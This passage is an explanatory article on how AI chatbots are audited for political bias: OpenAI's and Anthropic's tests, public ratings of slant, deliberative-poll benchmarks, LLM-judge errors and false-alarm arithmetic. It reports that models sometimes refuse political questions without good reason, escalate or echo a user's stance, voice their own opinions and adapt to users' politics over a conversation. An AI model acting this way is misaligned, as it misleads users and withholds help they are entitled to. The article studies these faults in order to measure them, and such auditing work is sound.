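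Experiments with so little power also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only fairly large estimates are statistically significant. The true effect of the default summaries may well be smaller than 0.14.

Researchers need fewer people if they also measure opinions beforehand. The required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after. If ρ is 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 290 people per group instead of 800. However, stating an opinion may make people stick to it, which is why Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask beforehand.

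Readers can't judge an assistant's influence from their own experience, because a shift of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale is far smaller than the normal week-to-week variation in one person's survey answers.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests

Companies can test the text of answers much more cheaply than they can test its effect on people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version calls border enforcement "racist", while the charged conservative one says the country "is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 graded each answer for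 five kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | What it means | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's view, beyond correcting facts | Puts the user's phrase "border crisis" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeats and amplifies the user's stance | "You're right to be furious about this" |
| Personal political expression | Gives a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the tax should go" |
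| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one view where several are legitimate | Lists three arguments for a tariff and none against |
| Political refusal | Declines to answer without a good reason | Won't explain what a ballot measure does |

The scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. The highest scores among older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, which appeared mainly in answers to charged questions. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is unbiased.

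Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. This may be a real weakness of the models, but the liberal questions could also have been more loaded. The test depends on the questions being equally provocative on both sides, which is hard to verify.

The larger problem is that OpenAI grades each answer separately. A grader will notice if an assistant says the tax should be abolished, but is much less likely to notice that answers about one party's policies keep ending on a criticism, because each answer could pass on its own.

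Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test using 1,350 matched pairs of requests, one from each political side, on 150 topics. The requests include essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether both sides got equally helpful answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also recorded refusals and whether each answer mentioned opposing views.

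| Model | Even-handedness | Did the test include the company's system prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal, which is sensible because the results vary from one run to the next. A model can be even-handed without often mentioning opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were almost equally even-handed, though Claude acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok in 34%.

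Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So many models now score close to 100% that the test no longer distinguishes well between them, but it can still reveal a model that regularly helps only one side. Anthropic was also working with three outside organisations (The Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project) on a broader review of how Claude treats political conversations and free expression.

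The same Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 39.3% when Phan and colleagues compared tone and framing instead of helpfulness. Anthropic points out that fewer models will look even-handed as a test measures more features.

### Letting people judge the answers

Auditors can ask ordinary people to rate answers instead of depending on an LLM judge. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives further results from the 180,126 judgements that 10,007 Americans made of anonymised answers. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant, and the raters perceived Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford GSB, they perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

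The most persuasive part of this is that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-wing slant. Republicans might have seen one because they disliked the views expressed, but Democrats had no such reason.

OpenAI's much more favourable account of its own models doesn't necessarily conflict with these ratings. The public rated models from before GPT-5, on different questions. People judged which way an answer leaned, while OpenAI's grader checked answers for breaches of a set of rules.

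The researchers also found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab. Readers can add such an instruction to their own questions, but it will help most with tone. They can't easily notice when an answer leaves out a fact they don't know, and neither could the people who rated these answers, so an instruction that makes answers seem neutral may still leave some omissions in place.

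### Deliberative polls as a standard

Ratings and matched pairs can show that answers lean, but not whether the people who use an assistant are influenced for good reasons. Someone who learns what a complicated policy does may reasonably change their mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll.

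In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens twice. Between the surveys, participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would shift if it had more time and information.

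Hewitt and colleagues used four such US polls, covering 65 proposals on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and the behaviour of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instructions to argue for a side.

About 44% of those who discussed the poll topics said the conversation had changed their views. The proposals that gained support tended to be those that had gained it in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for the general political questions and p = 0.01 for those about chatbots). The travel conversations produced no such pattern, so it probably came from discussing the topics themselves.

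This is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test. A correlation shows whether support rose and fell for the same proposals, not by how much. An assistant that moved people twice as far as deliberation did on every proposal would have the same correlation as one that moved them equally far.

One of deliberation's main benefits is that it can narrow the gap between parties. The polls had brought the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, but the conversations with models had no detectable effect on the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more readily than a person from the other party would, but they did not test this.

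They found no significant overall differences between the six models' influence, and participants' impressions of a model were a poor guide to its influence. People rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it moved opinions about as much. But the experiment was too small to show that the models are equivalent on any one topic, because each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people. By the formula above, comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 or larger, or somewhat smaller ones if opinions are measured beforehand.

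Deliberative polls are not fully neutral, because someone has to choose the briefing materials and the experts. They also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, one of the subjects on which voters most need balanced answers, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Even so, deliberative polls have an advantage over defining "neutral" as halfway between two parties, because people who disagree about where opinion should end up may still agree on a fair way of forming it.

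### Weak points in the audits

LLM judges make large audits affordable, but raw agreement rates can overstate how closely they agree. Anthropic reports that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of its judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. However, most of the pairs passed, so two graders would often agree by chance. If each passed 89.5% of pairs at random, which is the average of the six models' scores, they would agree 81% of the time. On this rough estimate, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.57. That is respectable, but far too low to treat the judges as interchangeable.

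The disagreements were about the quality the test was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one only acknowledged that the issue was complex, or was noticeably less persuasive than the other. Claude failed such pairs. Someone who had asked for help with an argument would probably agree with Claude.

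An AI judge can also have a political slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Judges with this tendency would report a left-wing slant in balanced answers and miss some right-wing slant. The study tested models on articles, so the error may differ for chatbot answers, but auditors should check for it with texts that people from both parties have already rated.

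Answers tested through an API can also differ from those users see. Anthropic included Claude's system prompt in its November test, but had to test GPT-5 and Gemini without one. When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, compared with the 95% Anthropic reported. A system prompt or a different grader could explain the gap.

Leaving out web search is a bigger gap. OpenAI excluded it from its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. But when Anthropic asked two of its models more than 600 questions about the midterms, one searched the web for 92% of them and the other for 95%. An audit without search misses the source selection that affects most of these answers. Auditors can avoid both problems by testing the app through real accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, but this is slower and gives them less control.

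Most audits also concentrate on American politics. OpenAI started with questions in American English and reports only early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Anthropic's topics are mainly American too, and its score gives each topic equal weight, however much voters care about it. Good results on American topics don't guarantee balanced answers about a coalition government in Germany or a state election in India. Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries, so the influence of a slanted answer may also vary by country.

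Finally, both companies graded single answers to single questions. The conversations in which chatbots adapted most to a user's politics lasted several turns.

### False alarms when slanted answers are rare

Auditing ordinary conversations for slant is a different problem, because most answers will have none. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well LLM judges detect ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including political manipulation. They produced answers that openly displayed each behaviour, mixed them with an equal number of normal answers, and asked ten models to tell the two apart.

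When the researchers described the behaviour to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of the cases on average and wrongly flagged 10% of the normal answers. This sounds good enough for an audit, but the usefulness of a flag depends on how common slanted answers are:

share of flags that are correct = (c × s) ÷ (c × s + f × (1 − s))

Here c is the share of slanted answers the judge catches, f is the share of normal answers it wrongly flags, and s is the share of all answers that are slanted. The table applies GPT-4.1's rates to 10,000 answers.

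| Slanted answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,400 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 880 | 900 | 49% |
| 100 (1%) | 88 | 990 | 8% |

The judge is equally good in every row. In the last row, it raises false alarms about so many of the 9,900 normal answers that more than nine flags in ten are wrong. (Srivastav and colleagues give an example in which only 2% of flags are correct when 5% of answers are affected. Their own formula gives that result for 0.5%, and about 18% for 5%.)

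The judges did worse without a description of what to look for. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the cases, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% of the normal answers. These rates are averages over very different behaviours, including unsafe computer code, so they are only a rough guide to political slant. Real slant is also subtler than the behaviour in this test, which the researchers deliberately made obvious.

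OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, which could still mean up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. If 1% of answers were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased under this estimate. False alarms can't have inflated the estimate much, because the total is so low, but OpenAI doesn't report how many biased answers its grader missed.

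Auditors can raise the share of flags that are correct by choosing political questions on which slant is more likely and by having people recheck the flagged answers. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms in the last row of the table. About 79 slanted answers and 50 normal ones would still be flagged, so 61% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Comparing the two sides helps even more. Suppose an assistant's answers are unfair to left-wing subjects 1% of the time and to right-wing subjects 6% of the time. The same judge would flag 10.8% of the answers about left-wing subjects and 14.7% of those about right-wing ones. Most individual flags would still be wrong, but the false alarms would largely cancel out in the comparison, leaving a difference of 3.9 percentage points. This works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often about both sides,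 and the results from Sakhawat and colleagues are a good reason for auditors to check that it does.
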